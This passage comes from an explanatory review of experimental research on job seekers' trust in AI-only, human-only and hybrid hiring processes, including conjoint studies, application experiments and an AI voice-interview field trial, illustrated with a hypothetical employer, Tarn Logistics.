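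This finding complicates the argument from consistency. An applicant who wants the employer to notice what sets her apart wants individual judgement, and she may think a system that treats everyone alike overlooks something about her. If so, she values recruiters partly for the same discretion that makes them inconsistent.

### Choosing between two hiring systems

These rating experiments did not control what participants assumed about accuracy. Someone who learns only that a human decides may expect fewer mistakes, so a preference for the human could be a preference for accuracy. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) separated these preferences with a conjoint experiment. They preregistered it by publishing their hypotheses and analysis plan before examining the data.

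In a conjoint experiment, researchers describe each option by several features and set every feature at random. Respondents choose between whole options, and the researchers use many of these choices to work out how much each feature matters. Respondents don't have to say directly what they care about, which they may find hard.

Wang and colleagues recruited 1,919 Americans who were looking for work. Each respondent made eight choices, so the experiment covered 30,704 descriptions of hiring systems. Each choice showed two systems side by side and asked which one the respondent would prefer to be evaluated by. That is close to asking about trust. The systems varied in six ways:

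- **Who decides:** the AI alone, a human choosing among applicants who pass an AI screen, or a human who receives the AI's suggestions.
- **Errors:** the system wrongly rejects about 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants.
- **Explanation:** applicants get a meaningful explanation of the decision, or none.
- **Opt-out:** applicants can or cannot ask for a human evaluation from the start.
- **Appeal:** a human will or will not review a rejection.
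- **Audit:** the system does or does not have an independent bias audit.

The main result for each feature is its average marginal component effect, or AMCE. This is the average change in the probability that respondents choose a system when one version of a feature replaces another. For AI suggestions to a human, compared with AI alone, it is

AMCE = P(chosen | AI suggests, human decides) − P(chosen | AI decides alone)

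Both probabilities are averages over all the other features and over the competing systems. Because every feature was assigned at random, both kinds of system had about the same mix of error rates, appeals and other features, so the difference comes from who decides. Respondents chose 32.0% of the systems where AI decided alone and 60.4% of those where AI made suggestions to a human, a gap of 28.4 percentage points. The regression, which also adjusts for small chance differences in the other features, gives 28.7 points.

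| Change to the system | Effect on the probability of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.287 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +0.257 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +0.285 |
| A human reviews a rejection | +0.156 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | +0.129 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +0.128 |
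| An independent body audits for bias | +0.068 |

Both kinds of hybrid did much better than full automation. The 32% figure understates the gap because about a third of the time, an AI-alone system was paired with another AI-alone system, so respondents had to choose one. Without those pairs, respondents chose the AI-alone system only about 23% of the time.

Respondents valued having a human in the decision about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%. A fully automated system could therefore match a hybrid only by making far fewer mistakes. In one pair that respondents saw, an AI-alone system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants and gave no explanation. The hybrid passed AI suggestions to a human, gave an explanation and wrongly rejected 30%. The two were otherwise the same. The human adds 0.287 and the explanation 0.128, while the extra errors subtract 0.285. If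 these effects add up, the hybrid is 0.13 ahead and respondents would choose it about 63% of the time.

Most respondents probably prefer to have a human involved. About 77% chose systems with a human at a higher rate than AI-alone systems, although eight choices are too few to measure one person's preference well. The positive AMCE doesn't prove a majority preference by itself, because an AMCE reflects how strongly people feel as well as what they prefer. The effect was similar for respondents who said an AI had evaluated them before (0.269) and for the rest (0.282), and a little larger for women (0.289) than for men (0.253).

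Wang and colleagues contrast their design with the main earlier conjoint study of human and algorithmic decision-makers, Bansak and Paulson's *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (2024). That study also varied performance at random, but its respondents judged decisions about other people. The respondents often preferred human decision-makers, though performance and context could change the preference. Wang and colleagues' 2026 experiment suggests that people also prefer a human when the decision is about them.

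### Do applicants want a person to correct mistakes?

Wang and colleagues designed their experiment mainly to find out why applicants value appeals, audits and human involvement. If applicants want an appeal because it corrects mistakes, they should value it more when the system makes more mistakes. If they want it because it shows them respect or gives them standing, its value might not depend on the error rate.

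As wrongful rejections rose from 10% to 30%, the effect of an appeal on choices grew by only 0.001. Failing to detect a change doesn't prove that there was none, so the researchers had decided in advance to treat any change within ±0.05 as negligible. The whole 90% confidence interval for the appeal, from −0.020 to 0.022, fell within that limit. The opt-out, the explanation and the audit passed the same test.

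The value of human involvement did not rise with the system's error rate. Its advantage over AI alone was 0.285 when the system wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. Wang and colleagues give the drop at 30% little weight because a second statistical model did not confirm it.

Respondents also paid little attention to what the human could do. They preferred AI suggestions to AI screening by only 0.030, and that margin hardly changed with the error rate. But a recruiter can consider a good applicant whom the AI would have rejected only if the AI makes suggestions instead of screening first, and this should matter more as wrongful rejections become more common. Managers at Tarn Logistics would get almost as much credit for meeting only the 100 applicants who passed the system's screen as for reading all 1,000 files.

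The hybrid's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it deserves trust. Respondents also read that a human decides, which implies that the human has real authority. They did not rate a process in which the human approves the system's scores without opening the files, or one in which the recruiter and the software company blame each other for a bad decision.

Wang and colleagues suggest that appeals may also have kept their value because respondents took the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was more accurate than its stated error rate implied. This would be the opposite of suspecting that an employer adds human review because it doubts its software. The experiment can't show whether respondents saw appeals this way.

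The choices were also hypothetical. Respondents had to pick one of the two systems, so someone who disliked both still counted as choosing one. Appeals and human evaluations seemed to require none of the time and effort they take in practice. People may also apply through a process they object to. On separate questions, respondents averaged 2.85 out of 5 on whether an employer using AI has the right to decide this way, but 3.24 on whether they intended to apply to such employers.

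### When only some applicants get a person

In the experiments by Kares, Lavanchy, Wang and their colleagues, no scenario described a recruiter deciding some applicants' cases while a system decided others. The argument from consistency therefore hardly applies to most of the hybrids that were rated well.

The opt-out and the appeal in Wang and colleagues' experiment come closest to the missing case. When AI decides alone but applicants can opt out from the start, those who ask for a human get one and the rest get the system. The opt-out raised the chance that respondents would choose a system by the same amount whether or not the system already involved a human. The appeal raised it slightly less when AI decided alone, but still by about 0.14 by the main estimates. On this evidence, people prefer automation with a human fallback to automation without one, even though a fallback that only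 some people use can lead to different results for identical applicants.

That doesn't settle how people would react to a split by case. Applicants choose whether to opt out or appeal, whereas in Tarn's split the system's score determines who gets a recruiter. Respondents also saw only what each system offered them, and weren't told that two applicants with the same qualifications might get different results because only one had asked for a person.

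Researchers could test the argument from consistency directly by telling applicants about the unequal treatment. One group would read that Tarn sends one file in four to recruiters, depending on how busy they are that day, and that for some applicants this means two identical files get different decisions about 35% of the time. Another group would read about a fully automated process that has the same rate of wrongful rejections but treats identical files identically. If the first group reported less trust, that would be direct evidence for the argument.

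## Does adding a human change who applies?

People who say they prefer a process with a human in it may not act on that preference. In Wang and colleagues' study, replacing AI alone with a human decision-maker advised by AI made people nearly 29 percentage points more likely to choose a process. In an experiment where people decided whether to apply, with money at stake, a similar change raised the application rate by about two percentage points.

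The two results are compatible. When people must pick one of two systems, a mild preference can decide which one they choose. But they will only decide not to apply at all if their dislike of a system outweighs what they could gain by applying.

### A paid decision about whether to apply

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) reports a preregistered online experiment with 1,191 UK residents, about half of them women. The experiment had two stages, and a random draw determined which of a participant's decisions counted for payment.

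The first stage measured how much participants liked to compete. They had 60 seconds to add as many pairs of two-digit numbers as they could. In the first round, they earned 40p for each correct answer. In the second, a tournament, only the best performer in a group of four earned anything, at £1.60 per correct answer. Before the third round, they chose between these two payment schemes. Irlenbusch and colleagues classed participants as competitive if they chose the tournament, as 37% of the men and 31% of the women did.

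In the second stage, participants wrote a short application for an imaginary job doing the same sums. They described their motivation and strategy, and guessed how many sums they had solved in the first round. An evaluator would score the application from 1 to 10, and participants could earn 60p per point.

They then decided whether to apply under each of four arrangements, shown in random order:

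- **Human only:** another participant, acting as the employer, scores four applications.
- **Human with GPT advice:** the employer sees ChatGPT's scores and then gives the final ones.
- **GPT with human advice:** ChatGPT receives the employer's scores and then gives the final ones.
- **GPT only:** ChatGPT scores the applications alone, using the older GPT-4o model.

Someone who applied won £16 if her application ranked first of the four, and nothing otherwise. Someone who stayed out received £4. A participant who cared only about her average winnings should therefore have applied whenever her chance *p* of ranking first satisfied

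16p > 4, or p > 0.25

The evaluators ranked all four applications whether or not their writers had applied, so participants didn't need to guess how many rivals would apply. Someone who applied under human-only evaluation but not under GPT-only evaluation either expected to do worse with GPT or was willing to give up an expected gain to avoid it.

### Did either hybrid attract fewer applicants than GPT alone?

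The table gives the percentage of participants who applied under each arrangement. The figures for all participants and for competitive men can be calculated from the other rates in the paper.

| Group | Human only | Human with GPT advice | GPT with human advice | GPT only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants (1,191) | 33.2 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 29.4 |
| Men (601) | 33.1 | 32.4 | 30.9 | 30.0 |
| Women (590) | 33.4 | 31.0 | 29.8 | 28.8 |
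| Non-competitive men (379) | 20.3 | 20.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 |
| Non-competitive women (406) | 23.4 | 20.0 | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Competitive men (222) | 55.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 | 54.1 |
| Competitive women (184) | 55.4 | 55.4 | 53.3 | 50.0 |

Compared with human-only evaluation, GPT-only evaluation cut the application rate by 4.6 percentage points for women (p = 0.010) and 3.2 points for men (p = 0.048). The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the type of evaluation had no effect. The experiment doesn't establish that AI deters women more than men, because the margin of error on each figure is larger than the 1.4-point difference between them.

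The hybrids also attracted fewer applicants than a human alone. When GPT decided with human advice, the rate fell by 3.6 points for women (p = 0.038) and 2.2 for men (p = 0.193). When a human decided with GPT advice, it fell by 2.4 points for women (p = 0.175) and 0.7 for men (p = 0.738). Irlenbusch and colleagues conclude that requiring human involvement does not eliminate people's aversion to AI in hiring.

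That conclusion doesn't support the argument against hybrids, because the paper's tests all use human-only evaluation as the baseline. More participants applied under either hybrid than under GPT alone. Of the 1,191 participants, 350 applied under GPT only, 362 when a human advised GPT and 378 when a human decided with GPT's advice. Adding a human adviser raised the application rate by 1.0 percentage point, and adding a human decision-maker raised it by 2.4 points.

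The paper gives no margin of error for these two gains, but the margin for its comparisons with human-only evaluation is about 2.2 points either way. If the margin is similar here, the gain from a human decision-maker is barely distinguishable from zero, and the gain from a human adviser could easily be due to chance.

The smaller groups also offer little support for the argument. Splitting participants by sex and competitiveness gives eight comparisons between a hybrid and GPT alone, and the hybrid had more applicants in six. Non-competitive women applied equally often to GPT with human advice and to GPT alone, while 119 competitive men applied to a human with GPT advice, compared with 120 to GPT alone.

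These are net figures, so they could hide some people who applied to GPT alone but avoided a hybrid. In the hybrids, either the human or the AI advised the other, so the experiment did not test how people respond when humans decide some cases and AI decides the rest.

### Competitiveness and the quality of applicants

In Irlenbusch and colleagues' data, the share of women among applicants hardly changed with the type of evaluation: it was 49.7% under human-only evaluation, 48.6% under GPT only, 48.4% under the hybrid where a human decided, and 48.6% under the hybrid where GPT decided. They still argue that AI could widen gender gaps, because it mainly deters non-competitive people and more women than men are non-competitive.

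Adding a human to the process seems to have done little to raise applications from non-competitive women. Ninety-five of them applied under human-only evaluation and 78 under GPT-only evaluation. Having a human decide with GPT's advice recovered three of those 17 lost applications, and having a human advise GPT recovered none. Among competitive women, ten fewer applied under GPT-only evaluation than under human-only evaluation, and having a human decide with GPT's advice recovered all ten.

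However, this contrast depends on how the researchers measured competitiveness. At the end of the first stage, participants also chose whether to apply the tournament payment to the sums they had already done in the first round. When Irlenbusch and colleagues used that choice as their measure, GPT-only evaluation lowered the application rate of competitive women by 9.7 points and of non-competitive women by only 2.5, which could be chance. They describe these results as qualitatively identical to their main ones, but for women the pattern is reversed. They also had no preregistered hypothesis about competitiveness, so this part of the study is tentative and needs follow-up.

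To study the quality of the applicant pool, the researchers calculated each participant's chance of ranking first in a randomly drawn group of four. If people judged their own prospects well, applicants would have better chances than non-applicants. Among competitive women facing a human evaluator, applicants' chances were 9.3 percentage points higher. Among competitive men, applicants' chances were slightly lower, by 1.0 point with a human alone and 2.6 points with a human advised by GPT. The researchers call this adverse selection, but neither difference among men is distinguishable from zero.

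The evidence that competitive men were overconfident is stronger. On average, they expected a score of 7.4 from a human and received 6.6. They expected 6.8 from GPT and received 4.7, yet more than half still applied. Non-competitive women expected 5.9 from GPT and received 6.2, the highest average of the four groups. Employers could therefore lose some well-rated applicants by using GPT alone, and a hybrid would not necessarily prevent this.

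The effect on the whole pool was small. Competitive men made up 31% of applicants under human-only evaluation and 34% under GPT-only evaluation, while non-competitive women made up 24% and 22%. A high score also didn't guarantee good performance on the job. The paper reports only that the correlation between scores and first-round sums exceeded 0.144 in every arrangement, which is a low threshold.

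### An AI interviewer and a human decision

A much larger experiment with real jobs found less resistance to AI. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2025) worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm that hires customer-service staff in the Philippines for American and European companies. The firm received 70,884 applications between March and June 2025, of which 67,056 were eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with an AI voice agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a choice between the two. As *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) points out, the main comparison between AI and human interviewers therefore covers 53,660 applications, not the full 70,000.

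Human recruiters made the hiring decision in every group. At the start of the call, the AI agent told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would review the interview and decide. After the interview, applicants took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, transcript and test results before deciding whether to make an offer.

In the terms used for Tarn Logistics, the AI group's process was split by stage, and the automated stage rejected nobody. The experiment compared this hybrid with a process in which people both interviewed applicants and made the decisions. It had no fully automated group, so it can't show whether people trust a hybrid more or less than full automation.

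Applicants who received offers accepted them at similar rates, about 92% after an AI interview and 94% after a human one (p = 0.086). In a survey, the AI group rated their willingness to recommend the firm at 8.97 out of 10, compared with 8.84 in the human group, and the two groups gave the interview similar ratings for fairness. Applicants found the AI interview less natural, but only 3.3% of the AI group reported gender discrimination, compared with 6.0% of the human group, though this difference is based on just 84 reports in total.

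The survey probably missed some unhappy applicants, because only 14% of recipients completed it. The interview transcripts are more likely to include unhappy applicants. In 5% of AI interviews, the applicant refused to continue talking to an AI, and in another 7% the system failed.

In a revised version of the same paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report that the AI's interviews were more structured and consistent than the recruiters' while still responding to what each applicant said. This matters for the argument from consistency because the hybrid process had more uniform interviews than the human-only one. An employer can reduce inconsistency by automating the stage where recruiters vary most, even if recruiters still make the decision.

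The partner firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position there as Chief AI Economist. The experiment covers one recruitment firm and one type of entry-level work. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* (2026), Jabarian thinks current voice AI is best suited to structured jobs with many applicants.

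### What applicants chose, and what the choice told the employer

Of those in the third group who made a choice, 78% asked for the AI interviewer. Chicago Booth Review lists objectivity, a more standardised interview and convenience as possible reasons. Convenience may matter most, because the AI could interview an applicant as soon as the invitation arrived, while a recruiter had to schedule a call.

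The way the firm offered the choice may also have favoured the AI. The AI agent phoned online applicants who did not respond to the invitation in time, explained how it worked and asked which interviewer they wanted. In this group, 82% chose the AI. A recruiter asked the applicants who came to a recruitment office, and 69% of them chose the AI. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who asked.

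Choosing an AI interviewer is also weak evidence of trust in AI decisions, because the applicants knew that a person would decide. Among survey respondents who expected AI to affect them badly at work, 65% still chose the AI interviewer.

The choice between the AI and a recruiter can itself influence the employer's decision. Applicants who chose the AI scored slightly lower on the tests, averaging 3.14 out of 6 for language and 47.5 out of 100 for reasoning, compared with 3.37 and 49.8 for those who chose a recruiter. An employer that notices this pattern could treat a request for the AI as a sign of a weaker applicant.

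Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of Tarn's applicants are strong, and 30% of strong applicants ask for a human interviewer but only 15% of weak ones do. Then two-thirds of those who ask for a human are strong, compared with about 45% of those who choose the AI. A strong applicant who picks the AI because she works during office hours is at a disadvantage before the interview begins.

Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises a paper by Jabarian and Pëllumb Reshidi that uses data from the Philippine experiment to model this problem. They considered three cases:

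- **The employer ignores the choice.** Applicants pick the interviewer who makes them look better. More people get hired, including more poor matches, so workers gain and the employer loses.
- **The employer uses the choice, and applicants don't know.** The employer hires more accurately. High-ability applicants gain and low-ability applicants lose.
- **The employer uses the choice, and applicants know.** Both sides act strategically. The employer and high-ability applicants gain slightly, while low-ability applicants do worse than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

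This matters for employers that offer a human as an alternative to AI. Wang and colleagues found that job seekers valued this option, but did not tell respondents that using it might affect their chances. An applicant who later learned that Tarn had judged her by her choice would have good reason to doubt its integrity. Tarn could prevent this by hiding the choice from whoever makes the decision. PSG's online process partly did this, because recruiters knew who had conducted an interview but not whether the applicant had chosen that interviewer.

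### Why the laboratory and field results differ

The experiments by Irlenbusch and by Jabarian and their colleagues conflict less than they appear to. In the laboratory, applications fell most when GPT decided alone, an arrangement that was not used in the Philippines. The laboratory arrangement closest to the Philippine one, in which a human decided with GPT's advice, lowered applications by 1.5 points overall, with a margin of error that includes zero.

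They also observed people at different moments. The Philippine applicants had already applied when the firm assigned their interviewer, so the experiment could count people who refused an AI interview but not people who would not have applied if they had known about it. Irlenbusch and colleagues make a similar point about Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler's *Aversion to hiring algorithms* (2026). All of its participants submitted applications, so it measured which evaluator they preferred, not whether they would apply.

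People also had different reasons to take part. Laboratory participants who disliked GPT could take a guaranteed £4 instead, and about two-thirds took it even when a human was the sole evaluator. Philippine applicants who refused the AI risked missing out on a job that paid roughly $280 to $435 a month. Choosing the AI could also save them time, which it could not do for the British participants. Most of the Philippine applicants were in their twenties, while the British participants had an average age of 44. The Philippine applicants were also fairly optimistic about AI, with 47% of survey respondents expecting it to affect them positively at work and 19% expecting harm.

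The format of an interview can deter applicants whether or not AI evaluates it. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly invited some applicants to record answers to preset questions and others to a live online interview with a person, and let a control group continue without an interview. Recorded interviews cut the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points, and live interviews cut it by 17, although only 94 people were in the live group.

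AI would evaluate about half of the people invited to record their answers and humans would evaluate the rest, so AI evaluation does not explain the 45-point drop. In a separate experiment with more than 600 people, Avery and colleagues found that participants saw recorded interviews as less fair and assumed that the employer had invited more candidates, which made their chances seem worse.

A low completion rate can look like distrust of AI when applicants object to something else. In *Better Together* (2025), only 1,108 of 4,323 applicants for four real jobs completed an AI interview. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, which may have put off many applicants, and none were offered a human interview of the same length for comparison.

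Applicants' beliefs about the alternative can even reverse the effect. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite an earlier field study by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, *Does artificial intelligence help or hurt gender diversity?* (2024), in which the prospect of AI assessment more than doubled the share of women among the top applicants for technology jobs. The women believed that AI would be less prejudiced than a human. But a real employer's use of AI may also affect how applicants see the company, such as how modern they think it is, and a field study can't easily separate that from their beliefs about AI.

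Dargnies and colleagues found that workers were more willing to accept an algorithm when they knew it ignored gender. Irlenbusch and colleagues hid participants' gender from both human and AI evaluators in half of their sample. This had no clear effect on applications from men or women, but the margins of error were too wide to rule out a change of several percentage points.

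## Does it matter when the human comes in and who has the last word?

"A manager takes part in hiring" could describe very different arrangements at Tarn Logistics. Managers might choose 20 supervisors from the system's shortlist and never see the 900 people it rejected. They might draw up the shortlist themselves and leave the final choice to the system, which could reject the candidates they liked best. Or the system might score everybody and let managers adjust the scores slightly, which would help only applicants who narrowly missed the pass mark.

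Job seekers in Wang and colleagues' study only slightly preferred AI advice to AI screening, but a human made the final decision in both cases. When researchers gave the final decision to an AI, they found a clearer difference in how fair people thought the process was.

### AI first or human first

In *Who should be first?* (Jiang, Qin and colleagues, 2023), 134 American employees read about a company that was adding AI to its job interviews. Half read that an AI would interview applicants and decide who passed, and that division managers would then interview those who passed and decide who got offers. The other half read the same description with the AI and the managers swapped.

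Participants then rated the process for procedural justice on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.28 when the AI went first and 2.80 when the humans did, a gap of half a standard deviation (p = 0.005). Each participant saw only one version, so the gap did not come from participants comparing the two.

Jiang and colleagues explain the result by ability-power fit, meaning how well an AI's abilities match the power it has. They argue that people usually think AI is worse than humans at judging other people, and that they see the second round as more powerful because it settles who gets the job. People therefore see screening applicants as a role that suits an AI's abilities, and making the offers as one that gives it more power than those abilities justify.

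The ratings are consistent with this. Participants rated the fit at 3.13 when the AI went first and 2.63 when it went second. Once the researchers adjusted for perceived fit, the effect of the order on fairness fell from 0.47 points to 0.06. But fit and fairness ratings were closely correlated (0.85), so participants may have treated the two sets of questions as nearly the same. The researchers also randomised the order of the rounds but not perceived fit, so people who disliked the process for some other reason could have rated it lower on both.

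The second round also isn't always the more powerful one. At Tarn, the first round cuts 1,000 applicants to 100 and the second cuts 100 to 20. An average applicant has a 10% chance of passing the first round and, if she does, a 20% chance of passing the second. The first round produces 900 of the 980 rejections. Jiang and colleagues did not tell participants how many people each round would eliminate, so participants may have assumed that whoever makes the offers is in charge.

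### When the AI seems more capable

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues recruited 183 employees in China through alumni networks and asked them about promotions instead of hiring. They again varied the order, but also varied the description of the AI. Some participants read that it could recognise candidates' abilities and personal qualities and rarely missed relevant information. Others read that it could evaluate only a few aspects of a candidate and might miss information.

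Participants again rated the process as fairer when the AI went first (3.55 versus 3.06). The table, calculated from the paper's regression results, shows how well they thought the AI's abilities matched its power.

| Description of the AI | AI first, human last | Human first, AI last |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | 3.57 | 2.62 |
| Capable | 3.46 | 3.28 |

Describing the AI as more capable made little difference to fairness ratings when the AI only screened candidates, but raised them considerably when it had the last word. The same regressions imply that giving the AI the last word lowered fairness ratings by about 0.8 points when the AI seemed limited and by about 0.14 points when it seemed capable.

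The descriptions changed opinions of the AI only slightly. Participants rated the ability of the capable version at 3.33 out of 5 and that of the limited version at 2.99. It is surprising that such a small difference removed most of the order effect, and each of the four groups had only about 45 people, so the result needs replication. If it holds, people who object to an AI having the last word do so because they doubt that it is good enough.

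### The same comparison in investment, shopping and promotion

In *Who Leads the Dance?*, Ling, Shao and Cai (2026) ran three online experiments on the order of human and AI involvement, one each on financial investment, recommendations to consumers and promotion at work. In all three, participants who read about an AI followed by a human rated the procedure and the outcome as fairer and were more satisfied with the process.

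The advantage was larger when participants thought the AI was less capable, which agrees with Jiang and colleagues' second experiment. It was also larger when the outcome was unfavourable, which Jiang and colleagues could not have found because their participants judged the process without learning anyone's result. Ling and colleagues base their account on uncertainty management theory, which holds that people pay more attention to fairness when they feel unsure. On that view, someone who gets bad news from a process that relies on a weak AI has the most reason for doubt, and so benefits most from knowing that a human made the final decision.

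The two sets of experiments therefore showed the same direction of effect and the same role for the AI's ability. The preference for a human at the end also seems to have persisted over the three years between the two papers, even though AI improved a great deal.

Hiring differs from investment and shopping because most job applicants never reach the second stage, whereas a customer who gets an AI's suggestions and then a human adviser's opinion benefits from both. If Tarn's system screens first, it rejects 900 of the 1,000 applicants before a manager sees their files. If managers screen first, they review all 1,000 applicants and the system assesses only the 100 who remain.

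People who judge the process from outside may therefore prefer an order that gives most applicants no human contact. Jiang and colleagues did not ask participants to imagine failing at a particular stage. An experimenter could tell some participants that the AI had rejected them in the first round, and others that managers had advanced them before the AI rejected them. This would show whether people still prefer AI first when it disadvantages them.

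### Why people think algorithms miss the whole person

Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020) argue in *When eliminating bias isn't fair* that people doubt AI's ability to judge others because they see algorithms as "reductionistic" in two ways. People think an algorithm turns a person into numbers, which loses whatever is hard to count, and then considers those numbers without their context. A system at Tarn might record that an applicant has a year less experience than her rivals but ignore that she spent that year caring for a parent.

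In their first experiment, 199 online participants read that a company had promoted or laid off half its workforce. Those who read that managers had chosen the workers rated the decision's fairness 4.92 out of 7, compared with 4.21 for those who read that an algorithm had chosen them. Participants thought that managers and algorithms gave similar consideration to countable things such as hours worked. But they thought the algorithm gave less consideration than managers did to qualities such as leadership skills and attitude toward clients (4.53 versus 5.43).

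Participants also guessed that the algorithm had considered more factors than the managers had, an average of 7.5 compared with 6.0, so their complaint was about the kind of information it used, not the amount.

Telling people that an algorithm considers the right things may not make it seem fairer. Newman and colleagues asked 213 students to prepare for a video interview that they believed could lead to real job opportunities. Some learned only whether a human or an algorithm would evaluate it. Others also read that the evaluation would cover their accomplishments, ideas, vocabulary, facial expressions, posture and tone of voice. These details made the human evaluation seem fairer but did not improve ratings of the algorithm. The students apparently doubted that the algorithm could use this information well.

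Human decisions can be reductionistic too. In their largest experiment, 1,654 employees of an American university read about a possible policy for deciding promotions, layoffs and pay. They rated a human-resources team at 3.52 for fairness and an algorithm at 3.35, a gap of only 0.11 standard deviations. The kind of information used made a larger difference. A policy based on qualities such as leadership and potential scored 3.58, and one based on measures such as hours worked and profitability scored 3.30.

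Adding a person should therefore help most when the person considers what the software seems to miss. A Tarn recruiter can answer this objection by reading an applicant's explanation for a gap in her employment, but not by only checking the system's addition.

### A human who adjusts and a human who decides

Newman and colleagues also tested whether it matters how much a human can do. They told 189 online participants that a company had set its annual bonuses in one of four ways:

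- **Algorithm only:** an algorithm decided the bonuses.
- **Algorithm with human adjustment:** an algorithm decided them, and the human-resources team could then raise or lower its figures by up to 10%.
- **Human with algorithmic option:** the human-resources team decided them and could consider an algorithm's recommendations.
- **Human only:** the human-resources team decided them.

Newman and colleagues predicted that a partnership would seem fairer than an algorithm alone only if the human was the default decision-maker, with the algorithm as an optional aid. Participants rated the two human-led processes as fairer than the two algorithm-led ones, by about 0.47 standard deviations (p = 0.002). The researchers conclude that people saw the algorithm with human adjustment much as they saw the algorithm alone.

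Their evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. They report that the algorithm alone seemed less fair than the other three processes combined, but the two human-led processes could have produced that result by themselves. They do not report a direct test of the algorithm alone against the algorithm with human adjustment. With about 47 people in each group, such a test could easily have missed a difference smaller than about 0.6 standard deviations. The experiment gives good reason to think that human-led processes seem fairer, but it does not establish that a small human adjustment is worthless, and it gives no sign that one makes a process seem less fair.

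Newman and colleagues also describe the human with an algorithmic option as comparably fair to the human alone, but they don't report a direct test of that either. Lavanchy and colleagues' results support the broader pattern, since their participants judged algorithm-driven recruitment less fair than recruitment in which an algorithm assisted a human.

The experiment on bonuses also changed two things at once, since humans in the version with human adjustment both came in later and had less power. Jiang and colleagues found that participants preferred the human to act last when that human could decide freely, so the 10% limit is a more likely reason for any doubts than the later timing.

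Such a limit would matter even more in hiring, where the result is a yes or a no. Suppose Tarn sets a pass mark of 60 and lets recruiters change any score by up to 10%. They could raise an applicant from 55 to 60.5, which passes, but they could raise someone who scored 50 only to 55, however impressive her file. Recruiters would formally have the last word on everyone, but they could change the result only for people who scored between about 55 and 66.

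Newman and colleagues also suggest pairing an algorithm with a human who assesses the qualities that are hard to measure. They think people might see this as the fairest process, but they did not test it.

### What must the human be able and willing to do?

*Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes human involvement worthwhile to the people subject to a decision. The researchers interviewed 21 people who rented out property to tourists about a system that Amsterdam had designed to help officials investigate reports of illegal holiday rentals. They sorted the answers using Mayer and colleagues' three components of trustworthiness.

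On ability, most interviewees welcomed AI for processing large amounts of data, and 13 saw it as useful for an initial screening. But eight said officials could correct its errors. One pointed out that databases can be out of date, so someone has to check. Checking requires an official who can find information the system lacks and act on it.

On benevolence, interviewees wanted an official who would listen. Six said that an AI could not consider context or let owners argue their case, and eight thought that officials would be willing to understand the finer points. Some also mentioned care, politeness and empathy, and one wanted to talk to someone who "can understand what I'm afraid of".

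All but one interviewee judged integrity by the basis for the decision, and whether a person was involved mattered less. They wanted the city to use relevant evidence and to state clearly which rule they had broken. One asked where the proof was if the city knew only that their flat was small and that a neighbour had complained. An official who only repeated the system's suspicion would not have answered that question.

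Only three interviewees were interested in the people who prepare the data or develop the system. This is a problem for employers that want credit for human involvement in designing their software. Sapia, for example, recommends that experts write the hiring criteria in advance. That may improve decisions, but applicants may not think of it as having a human in the loop.

Yurrita and colleagues then ran an online experiment with 223 people. In the automated version, an AI evaluated a reported property, and its result determined whether the owner received a warning letter. In the hybrid version, the AI flagged the property, then an official evaluated its output and used their own judgement to decide whether to send the letter. The official had the last word and could depart from the AI's output without limit.

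Participants rated the hybrid higher than the automated version on all three components of trustworthiness. The presence of the official accounted for 32% of the variation in ratings of ability, 24% for integrity and 18% for benevolence, which are large effects. The hybrid also scored 1.25 points higher for fairness on a seven-point scale. On average, participants still did not see the hybrid as benevolent, rating it −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, compared with −1.68 for the automated version.

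Ratings of the official's ability and integrity each predicted how fair participants thought the process was, but ratings of benevolence did not once the researchers controlled for the other two. An employer might therefore gain more from a recruiter who can find and correct mistakes than from one who writes sympathetic rejection letters. This is only a suggestion, because participants gave all the ratings in one questionnaire and the researchers did not vary the official's kindness or competence.

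The researchers suggest that the official's authority might partly explain why they found a clear benefit when some earlier studies had not. Those studies mainly had a human supervise decisions that the AI made, whereas here the AI only advised. Differences in method might also have contributed, because Yurrita and colleagues asked about the decision-maker's qualities before asking about fairness. They did not test an official who only supervised. Applicants may also react differently from property owners, who have no choice about dealing with the city and risk a penalty.

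### Which kinds of involvement are risky?

The clearest risk comes from having a human act first and letting a system overrule them later. Both Jiang and colleagues and Ling and colleagues found that people thought this order was less fair, especially when the AI seemed limited. For example, Tarn's managers might interview and recommend an applicant whom the system then rejects. She would know that people who met her wanted to hire her, and that no human would correct the system if it made a mistake. The managers may also resent the arrangement. Jiang and colleagues suggest that human-resources staff could feel less respected if an AI makes the final decision after them, though they did not study this.

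Even this arrangement may not be less trusted than full automation. Jiang and colleagues compared two hybrids with each other and had no fully automated group. The closest evidence is Irlenbusch and colleagues' experiment, where about as many people applied when a human advised GPT as when GPT scored alone. That doesn't support the idea that an overruled human puts people off more than no human at all.

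Giving a human a narrow power to adjust scores probably does little harm in itself, but an employer may be tempted to describe the adjustment as a human decision. If Tarn tells applicants that recruiters have the final say, an applicant who scored 50 could later learn that no recruiter had the power to pass her. She would then have reason to doubt the company's integrity, which mattered for fairness in Yurrita and colleagues' experiment.

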